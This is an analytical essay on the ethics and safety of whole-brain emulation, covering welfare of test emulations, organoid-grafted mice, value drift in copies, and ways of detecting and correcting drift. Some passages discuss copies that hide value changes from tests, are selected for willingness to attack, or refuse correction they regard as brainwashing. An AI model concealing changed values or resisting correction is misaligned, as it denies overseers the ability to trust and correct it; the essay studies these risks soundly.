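Saved states make reduction easier with emulations than with living animals. Living mice differ from one another, so researchers need groups of them to see whether a change had any effect. Engineers can run the same saved mouse twice, with and without the change, and know that nothing else differed. But runs are so easy to start that engineers may try thousands of settings instead of thinking about which are likely to work. A limit on whole-brain runs would discourage this. It would delay the work only slightly if engineers could quickly narrow the choice by reasoning, but greatly if only trial and error worked.

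As a refinement, Sandberg suggested to Live Science that researchers give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. Software could silence particular pain neurons without the side effects of a drug. He told MacSurfer that virtual painkillers might be much better than real ones, and that anyone who knows enough to build a brain that can suffer should know how to bypass its pain centres.

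Switching off the pain systems assumes that they work as the engineers think, which is partly what a test emulation is meant to establish. These systems also affect attention, learning, sleep and mood, so an emulation without them would differ from a normal mouse in all these ways, and the team could not tell which differences came from faults in the model. Giving a living mouse a painkiller before comparing the two would help only a little, because no real drug silences exactly the same neurons. Switching off pain would also leave fear and breathlessness.

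A programme could run most of its tests with the pain systems off, correct the faults it found, and then briefly repeat a few tests with the pain systems on. Repeating a tenth of the tests would add about nine days to a three-month stage. The team could not skip this second round, because a faithful copy of a human would need pain systems, and the team should find any faults in them before it emulates a person.

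Software can read the activity of every neuron in an emulation, which is a great advantage in monitoring for distress. A monitor could compare this activity with recordings from living mice in pain and stop the run if the two looked alike. But a faulty emulation might suffer in a way that matches no recording, so engineers would also need to watch its behaviour and treat long-lasting activity with no obvious cause as a warning. If monitoring used 5 per cent of the computing power, a three-month stage would take about five days longer.

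When the monitor raised an alarm, the team could pause the emulation, which would feel nothing while paused and could later continue from the same point. If twenty alarms each stopped all work for a day, the delay would be nearly three weeks, but engineers could usually work on something else in the meantime. On these illustrative figures, the second round of tests, the monitoring and the pauses would together add two to five weeks to a three-month stage. This is much less time than a programme would save by skipping the mouse, but a team that believed its rival was a month behind might still be tempted to skip these precautions.

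After a pause, the programme must decide whether to repair, store or delete the emulation. Storing a mouse emulation would be cheap, because it would fit on a single hard disk (about 2.5 terabytes, if a human emulation takes up three petabytes). Storage allows a later repair, but someone else could restart the emulation and bring back its suffering. Deletion ends that risk. The principle of analogy would generally allow deleting a mouse emulation, since laboratories kill living mice to end their suffering. BioEdge raises the question of whether deleting one of several identical copies is a death. It looks more like a death if the copy has had months of experiences that no other copy shares than if it has run for only a few seconds.

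### Damaged emulations

Human test emulations present a harder problem. If the law forbids doctors to end the life of a confused and unhappy patient, the principle of analogy suggests that engineers may not delete an emulation in the same condition. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's warning that this could leave society with "a large number of emulation 'patients'" to look after. Some might be incurable.

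At 40,000 dollars an hour, keeping a single patient running would cost 350 million dollars a year, and a dozen would cost more than 4 billion. A strict rule against deletion might therefore make a careful programme reluctant to run a human emulation too early, which would be good. A less careful programme might delete failed emulations before anyone could examine them and record them as software crashes.

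The team could pause the emulation, work on a cure using models of the faulty region, and wake it only when there was a reasonable chance of success. Unlike a patient in a coma, who grows older and may get worse, a stored emulation does not change. Pausing would also cut the cost from 350 million dollars a year to the price of some hard disks. But an indefinite pause is hard to distinguish from death, and the programme would have little reason to spend money on a cure once the patient was in storage. The law could require a programme to set aside money for each stored patient before the first run, and to justify the continued pause to an outside body every year.

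Some patients might be able to say what they wanted, and others might have left instructions before the scan. For the rest, someone would have to judge whether the emulation's life was worth continuing. Families and doctors already make such judgements for people on life support, but the judgements would be harder for an emulation, because a repair that is impossible today might be easy in ten years. That is a reason to store an emulation rather than delete it when it cannot be asked and nobody can run it without causing it distress.

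### Vulnerability and institutions

Even an emulation that was not in pain would be at its creators' mercy. Chomanski calls one being extremely vulnerable to another if it needs something that only the other can provide and the other is free to refuse. Whoever controls the computer can erase an emulation, change its moods or alter its whole world. Small children are nearly as dependent, but they grow up. An emulation could have an adult's mind and stay this dependent for its entire existence, without ever having agreed to it.

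Chomanski argues that this does not make creating emulations wrong in itself. In one thought experiment, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, turned into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child will carry an implant that lets Balthasar change its personality or kill it at any time. Balthasar could accept if everyone could be trusted to act justly, but accepting would be monstrous in a world of sadists. In the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions give people like him reasons not to abuse their power. Chomanski concludes that vulnerability is more a problem of institutional design than of individual researchers' ethics.

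The people who run the institutions are no more reliable than the researchers. Interest groups could capture a licensing body. Studies of child protection services have found little effect on children's welfare, and there is not much solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research subjects. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, although other federal rules cover them in publicly funded research. Chomanski therefore prefers competing protectors to a single one. Emulations could earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose their country of citizenship. For emulated animals, outsiders could sue abusive owners and keep part of the damages.

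These proposals suit emulations with jobs much better than test emulations. A copy that runs for ten minutes and is then reset to its saved state has no income and no time to hire anyone. An emulated mouse cannot complain, so its protection depends on outsiders finding out how it is treated. In a national crash programme, the state would own the emulations, write the rules and classify the evidence, so an emulation would have no one else to turn to for protection. Chomanski also mentions that people could hire an agency before their brains were scanned, which would help volunteers but not people who were coerced.

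Chomanski argues that a large programme would be hard to keep secret, and that protection agencies might find it by monitoring energy use. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 400,000 of them would use 280 megawatts before cooling. Outsiders would notice such a data centre, but they could not tell from its electricity use whether it was emulating people or running ordinary AI. Sixteen H100s emulating a mouse would use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few kitchen ovens, and nobody would notice. Inspectors would need access to the run logs as well as data on electricity use.

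Chomanski's general point still holds despite these difficulties. A programme's promise to treat its emulations kindly offers little protection if the people who made the promise can break it unseen and gain by doing so. The weakness of existing review boards is a reason to give reviewers the power to stop a run, not to exclude them.

### Mice with human brain tissue

A recent experiment on living mice shows how far welfare rules can fall behind the science. On 16 September 2026, a team led by Sergiu Pașca at Stanford University reported that it had bred mice without most of their cortex and filled the space with human brain tissue from organoids, small clumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells. According to NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), the mice lost some 14 million of their own neurons and received about 4 million human ones. The team hopes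 to use the mice to study conditions such as cerebral palsy.

*Xenocortical mice* (Farahany and Seth, 2026) reports that human grafts made up 92 per cent of the cortical tissue in the seven animals measured. The mice with grafts could remember which parts of a maze they had just explored, while mice without a cortex could not. They also spent less time in the centre of a dark chamber than either normal mice or mice without a cortex, and reared up on their hind legs less often than normal mice. Researchers conventionally read both behaviours as possible signs of anxiety. The lack of a mouse cortex could by itself explain the reduced rearing, since mice without a cortex reared no more often than those with grafts, but it cannot explain why the mice with grafts avoided the centre.

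None of this shows that the mice suffer more than other mice, or that they have any human-like abilities. Farahany and Seth think the mice may well feel nothing at all, because activity in the grafts resembles that of a human fetal brain in mid-pregnancy more than that of a waking brain. Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that nobody can yet tell whether the tissue reproduces properties of a human brain or only looks similar.

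Lavazza (2026) warns in *When sentience becomes a moving target* that a mouse with a rebuilt brain might keep its capacity to suffer but lose the usual ways of showing it. The mice pulled away from heat and touch much as normal mice did, but researchers cannot tell from a reflex how the pain feels. Lavazza therefore wants researchers to reassess the animals repeatedly as the graft matures. He also wants them to count all the harm the experiment causes, including the killing of littermates with normal brains to reduce competition for resources. An emulation that engineers correct every week would need repeated assessment for the same reason.

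Existing rules were not designed for animals whose minds might change. The 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) observes that animal welfare committees judge procedures on the assumption that a species has fixed capacities. The main professional guidelines on stem cell research, substantially revised only three times in 18 years, call for monitoring the animals but do not specify which findings should stop an experiment. Louisiana and Arizona prohibit animals with brains made mostly of human tissue, but both states exempt transplants done after birth, like the Stanford team's.

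Ten months before the experiment was published, the conference proposed setting triggers for extra review. Farahany and Seth found in October 2026 that no guidance yet specified those triggers. The Stanford team chose to consult an outside board, of which Farahany was an unpaid member, and to end its study when the human cells were 177 days old, before they could form a connection that some researchers regard as a marker of consciousness. Under the guidelines that Farahany and Seth describe, a team racing a rival could probably have skipped both precautions.

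An emulated mouse would have even less protection, because it is not legally an animal. Farahany and Seth's proposals for the living mice would be easy to apply to emulations. Researchers would file a plan before starting, report on welfare at fixed intervals, publish the results in a standard form, and undergo independent review before crossing any preset threshold. The thresholds could include adding the update rules, running for more than a day, switching on the pain systems, and moving to a new species. Reviewers could also reasonably act on weaker evidence than an animal committee can, because the team could resume a paused run the next day, whereas ending an animal experiment usually means killing the animal.

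## Copies whose values or sanity differ from the original's

A finished copy is harder to pause and examine than a test emulation, because people rely on its work. Even if it was sound when it was released, its values or sanity may have changed a good deal six months later.

### What counts as drift

A copy drifts when its values, personality or sanity change in ways the original's would not have. Suppose a programme copies an arms inspector known for her patience. If the copy slowly becomes suspicious of everyone because its synapses strengthen a little too easily, it has drifted. If it was already paranoid when it woke, the scan or the model damaged it, and a psychiatrist could detect the damage on the first day. If it becomes less trusting after a colleague lies to it, that is ordinary change, because the inspector would have reacted the same way. If engineers made it more suspicious so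 that it would catch more cheating, they edited it.

The boundaries are not always clear. Faulty update rules are present from the first run, but they count as a cause of drift because the copy wakes with the inspector's character and loses it later. An edit can also cause drift, for example if a change meant to improve memory gradually lowers the copy's mood.

A harder case is a copy that falls into despair because it has no body and cannot go home. The emulation may be perfectly faithful, since the inspector it was copied from might also have despaired in that position. But she would not have despaired in her own house, so the copy has drifted from her. Better scans and update rules would help a copy with faulty synapses but not this one, although both copies pose the same problem for anyone relying on their judgement.

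### Slightly wrong update rules

The best evidence that small errors in the update rules would matter comes from medicine. SSRIs, the most common antidepressants, change how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, a class of anxiety drugs, make it harder to form new memories. Changing a single amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, slightly changes how people think. Lack of sleep stops the brain from consolidating the day's memories, partly by interfering with protein production. None of these effects requires a different wiring map, so faulty update rules could affect a copy much as a long-term drug affects a person.

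The same evidence also suggests that a small error need not destroy a copy's values, since millions of people take SSRIs for years and remain recognisably themselves. But a copy cannot stop using its update rules the way a patient can stop taking a drug or have a doctor adjust the dose. An engineer's error might also push the emulation into a state that no living brain can reach, which psychiatrists would have no experience of treating.

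A hurried programme might also cause drift by trying to save money on the copy's sleep. At 40,000 dollars an hour, eight hours of sleep, during which the copy does no work, would cost 320,000 dollars at natural speed, or 64,000 at five times natural speed. Engineers might shorten the sleep, or replace it with a program meant to consolidate memories faster, without knowing everything that sleep does.

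### Gaps that engineers fill with machine learning

Engineers will not have measured everything an emulation needs. They could fill the gaps by training a machine-learning model until the emulation as a whole behaves correctly. Suppose they do not know how synapses in the hippocampus change overnight. They could train a model to replace that process until the copy remembers a list of words in the morning as well as the volunteer did. The model might achieve this in a way that no brain does. The copy might remember the words correctly while its old anger never fades, because nobody tested for that.

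Such a copy could be convincingly human for 30 seconds, slightly odd after a day and very strange after a month. Its behaviour over 30 seconds depends almost entirely on the measured wiring, but over weeks, more and more of its memories, habits and attitudes come from the part that engineers trained. If each half-minute had a one in a thousand chance of causing a lasting wrong change, a copy would have a 98 per cent chance of getting through a ten-minute test without one, but only a 6 per cent chance of getting through a whole day.

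Training also favours whatever engineers can score, and it is much easier to score whether a copy solves a problem than whether it still cares about the same people. Each round of training may therefore make the copy more capable and less like the original. That would undermine the main reason for trusting an emulation, which is that its values came from a person.

A team can reduce the danger by training on mechanisms instead of behaviour. Researchers could check the method proposed by Kording and colleagues against real tissue, but each scan destroys the tissue, so they would have little data for checking predictions about changes over weeks.

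### Isolation, speed and other copies

Even a perfect emulation would live in conditions that no person has experienced. The nearest comparison for isolation is solitary confinement, which can make prisoners anxious, depressed or psychotic. A copy might be better off than a prisoner if it had a pleasant virtual house and interesting work, or worse off if it believed that the original's loved ones had already held a funeral.

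Running a copy fast would make its isolation worse. At five times natural speed, a visitor's two-second pause would seem to last ten seconds, and a friend's week away would feel like five weeks. The programme could slow the copy down for visits. But if the copy spent two of every 24 hours it experienced with visitors at natural speed, its overall speed would fall from 5 times natural speed to 3.75, a 25% loss that would matter to a programme in a race.

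Other copies running at the same speed could provide company. People evolved in small groups, so a handful might be enough, although five copies would need about 100,000 chips. But being one of several copies could be a strain. The inspector's copies would all remember the same marriage, and at most one could resume it. Each might also wonder whether the programme would keep it or one of the others. Nobody knows how people would cope with meeting copies of themselves, and volunteers couldn't rehearse it before the scan as they could the isolation.

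### Whether brains can absorb the errors

People who favour simple brain models reply that brains tolerate a lot of damage. Patients who have lost large pieces of brain to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. Artificial neural networks keep working when engineers remove some connections, store numbers less precisely or add noise. Larger networks usually depend less on any one neuron. A brain that evolved to run on noisy, unreliable cells should be at least as robust.

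This is a good reason to expect an imperfect emulation to stay coherent, but a weaker one to expect it to keep the original's character. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain speak normally but behave like different people. Survivors of brain injury also recover partly by relearning, which depends on working update rules, so faulty update rules could impair an emulation's recovery. Some functions also have few spare neurons. The usual form of narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day, follows the loss of some tens of thousands of neurons that make a chemical called orexin, fewer than one in a million of the brain's total.

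The reply also works much better for independent errors than for systematic ones. Suppose a neuron adds up signals from 10,000 synapses of equal strength. In one emulation, each synapse is wrong by a random amount, typically 10 per cent, with as many too strong as too weak. The errors mostly cancel, so the neuron's total input is typically wrong by only 0.1 per cent (10 per cent divided by the square root of 10,000). In a second emulation, every synapse is 1 per cent too strong. These errors don't cancel, so the total is 1 per cent too high, which is ten times the typical error in the first emulation even though the individual synapses are ten times more accurate.

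Errors can also build up over time. If a faulty rule strengthens a synapse by an extra 0.1 per cent every day, the synapse will be 44 per cent too strong after a year. Random daily errors of the same size would typically leave it only about 2 per cent off. Living brains have processes that pull runaway synapses back towards normal, so drift in an emulation should be slower if engineers have included those processes and got them right.

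LSD shows that a small systematic change can have large effects. If one microgram of a 100-microgram dose reaches the brain, that is about 11 molecules per synapse, yet the drug alters perception and thought for hours. The molecules act on the same kinds of receptor throughout the brain, so their effects do not average out.

Defenders of simple models can fairly reply that LSD visibly changes the behaviour of small groups of neurons in a dish, so a laboratory that compared its model with such a group would notice an error of that kind long before it built a whole brain. A modest number of well-chosen comparisons might remove most of the large systematic errors, and the brain might tolerate the rest. Only experiments can show how many comparisons are enough. They are most likely to miss errors that matter only in unusual conditions. If engineers left out part of the response to prolonged stress,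 a copy might seem normal for a year and then fail to recover from a bereavement.

### Noise that separates a copy from its original

Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that even an excellent emulation of a person would develop differently from the original, because neural activity fluctuates randomly. Shores draws on research suggesting that this randomness is what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called "wild", meaning that extreme events happen far more often than a bell curve predicts and a single odd event can have effects at unpredictable times long afterwards. A person and a copy who began with indistinguishable minds might therefore end up very different.

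Shores compares the problem to copying a slot machine. If the copy always gave the same results as the original, a gambler could use it to predict the original, which would defeat the purpose of a slot machine. If the copy produced its own random results, it would work like the original but soon show different symbols. Similarly, an emulation that captures the brain's randomness may have to become a different person.

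Shores reports that Bostrom and Sandberg reply that noise rules out an exact match but does not stop an emulation from having meaningful brain states. The definition of drift strengthens their reply. If there had been two identical inspectors, noise would have made them diverge too, and one might have gone back to work while the other retired to grow roses. A copy that does either has diverged from the original but has not drifted, because the original could easily have done the same.

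The argument would still succeed if the emulation had the wrong kind of noise. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest producing the noise with a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random. If the generator produced mild, independent fluctuations where the brain has rare shocks with lasting effects, every copy would have the same fault. Programs can also generate noise with lasting effects, but engineers would first have to measure the brain's noise.

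### Why a racer might deploy a drifted copy

Faults in the update rules can take weeks or months to appear, so researchers who test a copy for a week and then put it to work might honestly believe the copy is sound.

The programme could look for slower faults by running the copy faster than natural speed. At five times natural speed, six months of experience would take about five weeks and cost some 35 million dollars, which is little compared with the tens of billions that a first human emulation might cost. But five weeks may be a large part of a team's lead in the race. Running the copy this fast would also isolate it, so the trial itself might cause drift, and the team would not know whether the update rules or loneliness had caused it.

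A change in the copy is easy to explain away once the original has been destroyed. With the inspector dead, a manager who wants to keep to the schedule can say that anyone might become short-tempered in such a demanding job. The copy may sincerely agree, because people whose outlook changes slowly often feel that they have just learned more about the world.

Some drift would also be convenient for the programme. A copy that had lost some of the original's anxiety might work longer hours, and one that had lost some of her stubbornness might raise fewer objections. Managers would quickly investigate a copy that became lazy or hostile, but they would have much less reason to investigate one that became easier to work with, even though its judgement might have changed just as much.

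### Selecting volunteers and copies

Selection could make copies unusual even before any drift. A destructive scan with unknown odds of success will attract people who accept extreme risks, and they may also be willing to risk other people's lives. If engineers then offer to improve the copies by trial and error, most of the altered versions will be worse than the originals and some will be mentally ill, so the copies that agree will be those who are not horrified by this.

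Some researchers also fear that uploading will attract selfish people who want power. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, looked for signs of this in a survey of 1,007 English-speaking adults. Participants filled in personality questionnaires, then read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain to a computer, and his body falls limp as he wakes up inside it. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to be calculating and manipulative, tended to approve more of what the scientist did (a correlation of 0.18).

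The result is weak evidence about who would volunteer. The researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy, but it was not robust, and they found the stronger link with Machiavellianism in an exploratory analysis. They also asked whether the scientist had acted rightly, not whether participants would do the same. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in approval. Approval correlated more strongly, at 0.26, with a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several, and some people who think that way may simply hate death and suffering.

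Even so, a weak correlation could matter if a programme recruited only the keenest people. If the correlation held at the extremes and approval predicted volunteering, the most enthusiastic 1 per cent would on average score higher on Machiavellianism than about 68 per cent of the population. That would justify screening volunteers carefully, but not presuming that they are dangerous. Recruiting enthusiasts also has some benefit, since many people who are enthusiastic about uploading worry about AI safety. The long public competition that Feygin and colleagues proposed would screen out people with a strong interest in power, but a rushed programme would probably shorten or drop it.

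The programme's choice among finished copies may have a larger effect. Suppose the inspector would never have approved a surprise attack, but drift makes 2 copies in 100 willing to do so. A programme that runs 200 copies and keeps only the willing ones will end up with about four. If it makes all its working copies from those four, every one will have the fault. Managers could do this unintentionally by keeping only the copies that caused the fewest delays.

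### Copies that agree to be deleted

In 2010 Shulman predicted that such selection could lead to superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A member could start from a rested, alert saved state, do a short task, and let the programme delete it so that a fresh copy could use the computer. Copies that cared about their own survival would try to escape. Shulman estimates that working this way might make copies several times more productive on tasks that take less than an hour.

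Even unedited copies of some people might accept being deleted. Someone who thinks psychological continuity is what matters in survival might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it millions of times if other copies could carry on with her life. Owners could strengthen this willingness by training thousands of copies in different ways, keeping the best results and deleting the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive.

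Competition would then spread these methods. If emulations were cheap, owners would make more of them until a copy's wages only just paid for its computer, and a group with a modest advantage could price all the others out. A country that banned the practice might fall behind one that allowed it. Shulman warns that owners under this pressure might adopt changes that raise output but also raise the risk of insanity or altered values. War could also become more likely, because a superorganism might see losing nine tenths of its population in a first strike it launched as a loss it could reverse by building more computers, while people who value their own lives would see it as a catastrophe.

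The economic part of this argument depends on emulations being cheap. At $8,000 to $40,000 for an hour of a copy's work, nobody would fill an economy with them. But a state could use a few dozen copies for tasks it would trust to nobody else, and in that case race pressures would replace market pressures.

Shulman also proposes deleting copies to prevent drift. Engineers could test a saved state exhaustively for loyalty, then replace every copy after a short period of work, before its values had time to change. A treaty inspector, for example, could work for eight hours before a fresh copy took over. States might even let teams of these inspectors into secret sites, because the inspectors would return to an earlier state and forget what they had seen.

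Replacing copies from a saved state would work only for jobs that need no lasting memory. If a copy must learn something over several months, engineers have to make a new saved state at the end, and any drift during those months becomes part of it. Replacement also cannot fix a fault in the first saved state, and a thousand copies with that fault would all make the same mistake. The method would require either people who do not mind repeated deletion or copies trained not to mind it. In the second case, the owners would be deliberately changing the copies' values in order to prevent drift. Shulman concludes that society might do best to select and test the earliest emulations carefully, since later ones may descend from them. A race would leave little time for this selection and testing.

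### Checks that could catch drift

Laboratory validation can show whether a model predicts the activity of neurons, but checking a particular copy for drift would require a different kind of record, begun before the scan. Over several months, psychologists could ask the volunteer to make difficult decisions, settle disputes between strangers and talk about the people she loves. They should include days when she is tired, ill or upset, to learn how much she varies.

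Suppose the inspector's willingness to trust strangers averages 60 on a scale of 0 to 100 over fifty sessions, with a standard deviation of 5. If a copy scores 52 in one session, it may only be having a bad day, but if it averages 52 over ten sessions, it has almost certainly changed, because the average of ten sessions would normally fall within about 3 points of 60. The team would then have to find out why, since the cause might be drift or an ordinary response to something that happened to the copy.

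The tests would need new situations, because the copy would remember the old questions and might remember the answers. A copy that wanted to hide a change, or had not noticed it, could repeat the inspector's answers. Psychologists should therefore write additional tests before the scan, try them on other people the volunteer's age, and keep them from her and the engineers.

Running several copies from one saved state could help to separate noise from systematic faults. If five copies in similar conditions change in different ways, the likely causes are noise and their separate experiences. If all five become more suspicious, the cause may be a systematic fault in the model or the conditions they live in. Giving one copy a quiet life with friends while the others work would help to show which. But every extra copy may also be a person, with the same claim to good treatment as the first.

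Saved states also allow a check that nobody can perform on a living person. The team could start a copy from the first day's saved state, let it talk to the copy that had been working for six months, and ask the earlier copy whether the later one still had its values. The earlier copy would be the nearest thing to the dead original. But it might object to ordinary changes, as many 20-year-olds would object to the opinions they will hold at 50, so its verdict alone could not decide the matter. It would also need protection from pressure, because a negative verdict could end the project.

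People who knew the original could also judge whether the copy differs, preferably without being told which conversations are the copy's. Researchers could show the inspector's husband 20 pairs of conversations on similar subjects, one from before the scan and one from the copy, and ask which was which. If he were guessing, he would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. If he did that well, the researchers would ask what he had noticed. It might be something harmless, such as a new turn of phrase, or something more worrying, such as the copy never asking how anyone is.

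These checks take time, and none of them can detect a change that has not yet happened. A programme would therefore need to repeat them for as long as it used a copy. It would also need to decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the copy, because once the copy was indispensable, the programme would probably find a reason to continue.

### Whether making a copy safe means mistreating it

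Several of these checks involve watching a copy, confining it or testing it without warning. Bradley and Saad argue that this is a deep problem, because anyone who creates a mind that deserves moral consideration has a strong reason to make sure it is safe, but the usual ways of doing so would be serious wrongs if the mind were human. They identify ten such wrongs in their story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds by averaging thousands of brains. Emma wakes up incoherent, so the company has to shape her values by trial and error, whereas a good copy of a single volunteer wakes with values of its own. The last column of the table suggests how far a careful programme could use that difference.

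| Wrong | What the company does to Emma | What a programme could do with a volunteer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her to sell her services, knowing that she will suffer | Plan for a good life and set aside money for it |
| Destruction | Deletes many unsatisfactory versions | Store them for later repair |
| Suffering | Uses stress and fear to remove unwanted thoughts | Observe the copy without punishing it |
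| Deception | Makes her believe that she has escaped | Ask for agreement to unannounced tests |
| Brainwashing | Rewrites her beliefs and goals | Make repairs only with agreement |
| Surveillance | Reads her thoughts in secret | Tell the copy, and limit who sees the records |
| Exploitation | Hires her out without pay | Pay the copy and let it refuse work |
| Confinement | Keeps her in a sealed virtual world | Set an end date that an outsider can enforce |
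| Stunting | Limits abilities that might be dangerous | Limit only access to dangerous equipment |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote, property or contracts | Appoint a representative until the law changes |

Bradley and Saad doubt that measures like these would be enough. An innocent person kept in a comfortable prison is still imprisoned, and one representative inside a company cannot make up for having no political rights. They also point out that informed consent conflicts with deception. Emma cannot give informed consent to a process that works only if she does not understand it, or to one that creates the values that lead her to agree. Designing her to enjoy her treatment would not help much, because it would deny her the chance to form her own values. They add that an emulation with an unfamiliar psychology might suffer in ways that nobody has thought to look for.

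Their objection to consent is strongest for Emma. A volunteer's copy can think about the tests before they begin, with values the programme did not choose. It could agree to some surprises without knowing when they would come, much as patients in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo. It would have to be free to say no, so the programme would need somewhere safe for it to live if it failed or refused the tests. A team racing to have a working copy next month is unlikely to have prepared such a place.

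The problem returns when a copy has drifted. Suppose the inspector's copy has become convinced that only a surprise attack can prevent a war. The engineers know which synapses have become too strong and offer to correct them. They consider this a repair because it would restore the original's values, but the copy believes it has finally understood the situation and considers the operation brainwashing. On its first day, the copy could have signed an instruction asking for correction if this happened, as some people with bipolar disorder do for future episodes of mania. That would give the engineers some justification, but they would still be overruling someone who can argue that they are wrong. They could avoid this by pausing the copy or keeping it away from weapons while an outside panel heard both sides.

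The company in the story also gives Emma an aversion to reflecting on her own values, because reflection might make her dangerous. Doing this to a volunteer's copy would be wrong. It would also be unsafe, because it would remove one of the few checks that work all the time. A copy that can reflect may notice that it has become colder or more afraid, and tell someone.

Bradley and Saad consider two defences the company might offer. The first is that Emma's life is good on the whole and that she would not have existed without the tests. They answer that later benefits do not erase an earlier wrong, and that pleasure for one version of Emma cannot compensate another version that the company deleted. The second defence is that a less scrupulous rival would treat its emulations even worse. They call this reasoning perversely self-fulfilling, since the race each company fears exists because they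 all reason this way. The leader has a special duty not to make the race worse. They admit that the ethics of races is difficult, and a leader that slowed down would still need some assurance that the rival would not overtake it.

The story's scale is far beyond what current hardware could support. In one stage, Emma has about 10 million years of experience in just under two years. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips and ran at no more than five times real time, this would take about 20 billion chips, or 500 times the world's expected stock at the end of 2026. Bradley and Saad set the story in 2080 and do not offer it as a forecast. A smaller programme would still wrong each emulation in the same ways, though there would be fewer of them.

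Their argument also does not require certainty that Emma is conscious. They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that she has interests comparable to a human's below 1 per cent, and that even a 1 per cent chance means the company has to justify what it does. They do not claim that it is impossible to make such a mind safe ethically. They tentatively suggest a moratorium until someone has a plan for doing so, bans on particular designs, research funding, legal protection, and a tax that rises with both the signs of consciousness in a system and the harshness of its treatment. The tax might influence a company, but it would give little incentive to a state running its own programme, because the state would pay the tax to itself.

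For copies of individual people, the argument supports a narrower conclusion than a ban on all emulation. The most serious wrongs come from shaping a mind until it is useful. A faithful copy doesn't need such shaping, but the need grows as the copy becomes less faithful. Careful work on the update rules before the scan would therefore protect the copy as well as the public, because the makers would have less need to shape it.

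### What the programme owes a drifted copy

Before the scan, the programme might have promised the inspector that her copy would run for at least ten years, do no military work and see her family every week. If the copy is paranoid and hates its visitors after two years, a manager might argue that the promise no longer applies, because it was about the inspector's copy and this one is no longer recognisably her.

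The programme's promises still hold even if the copy is a different person from the original. An employer that promised to care for a worker injured in its factory would still owe that care if the injury had changed the worker's personality. The copy did not choose its update rules. If the programme could cancel its promises whenever a copy drifted, it would benefit from its own shortcuts, because it would owe the least to the copies it had tested least.

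The programme should keep its promises to care for a copy whose values or sanity have drifted, because the copy still needs running time, protection from pain and deletion, and the right to a representative. It could withhold promised powers, such as a seat on a defence council or control of the inspector's savings, on the same grounds as for a human who had become dangerous or confused. But it should have to show that this particular copy is unfit, because a general suspicion of emulations would be too easy to use as an excuse.

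The copy's wishes may also have changed. If it no longer wants to see the family, nobody should force it to, although someone would have to explain its decision to them. If it now volunteers eagerly for military work, the programme should be slow to accept, because the inspector excluded that work when she was well, and the programme may have caused this convenient change of mind through its own error. An independent examiner could assess whether the copy understands the work, whether its reasons make sense and whether it would still volunteer after treatment.

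If the copy refused repair, the programme could leave it unchanged, correct the update rules in the first day's saved state, and start a second copy from that state. The second copy would be much more like the inspector, but it would not replace the first. Both would remember the promise, and the programme would have to keep it to both.
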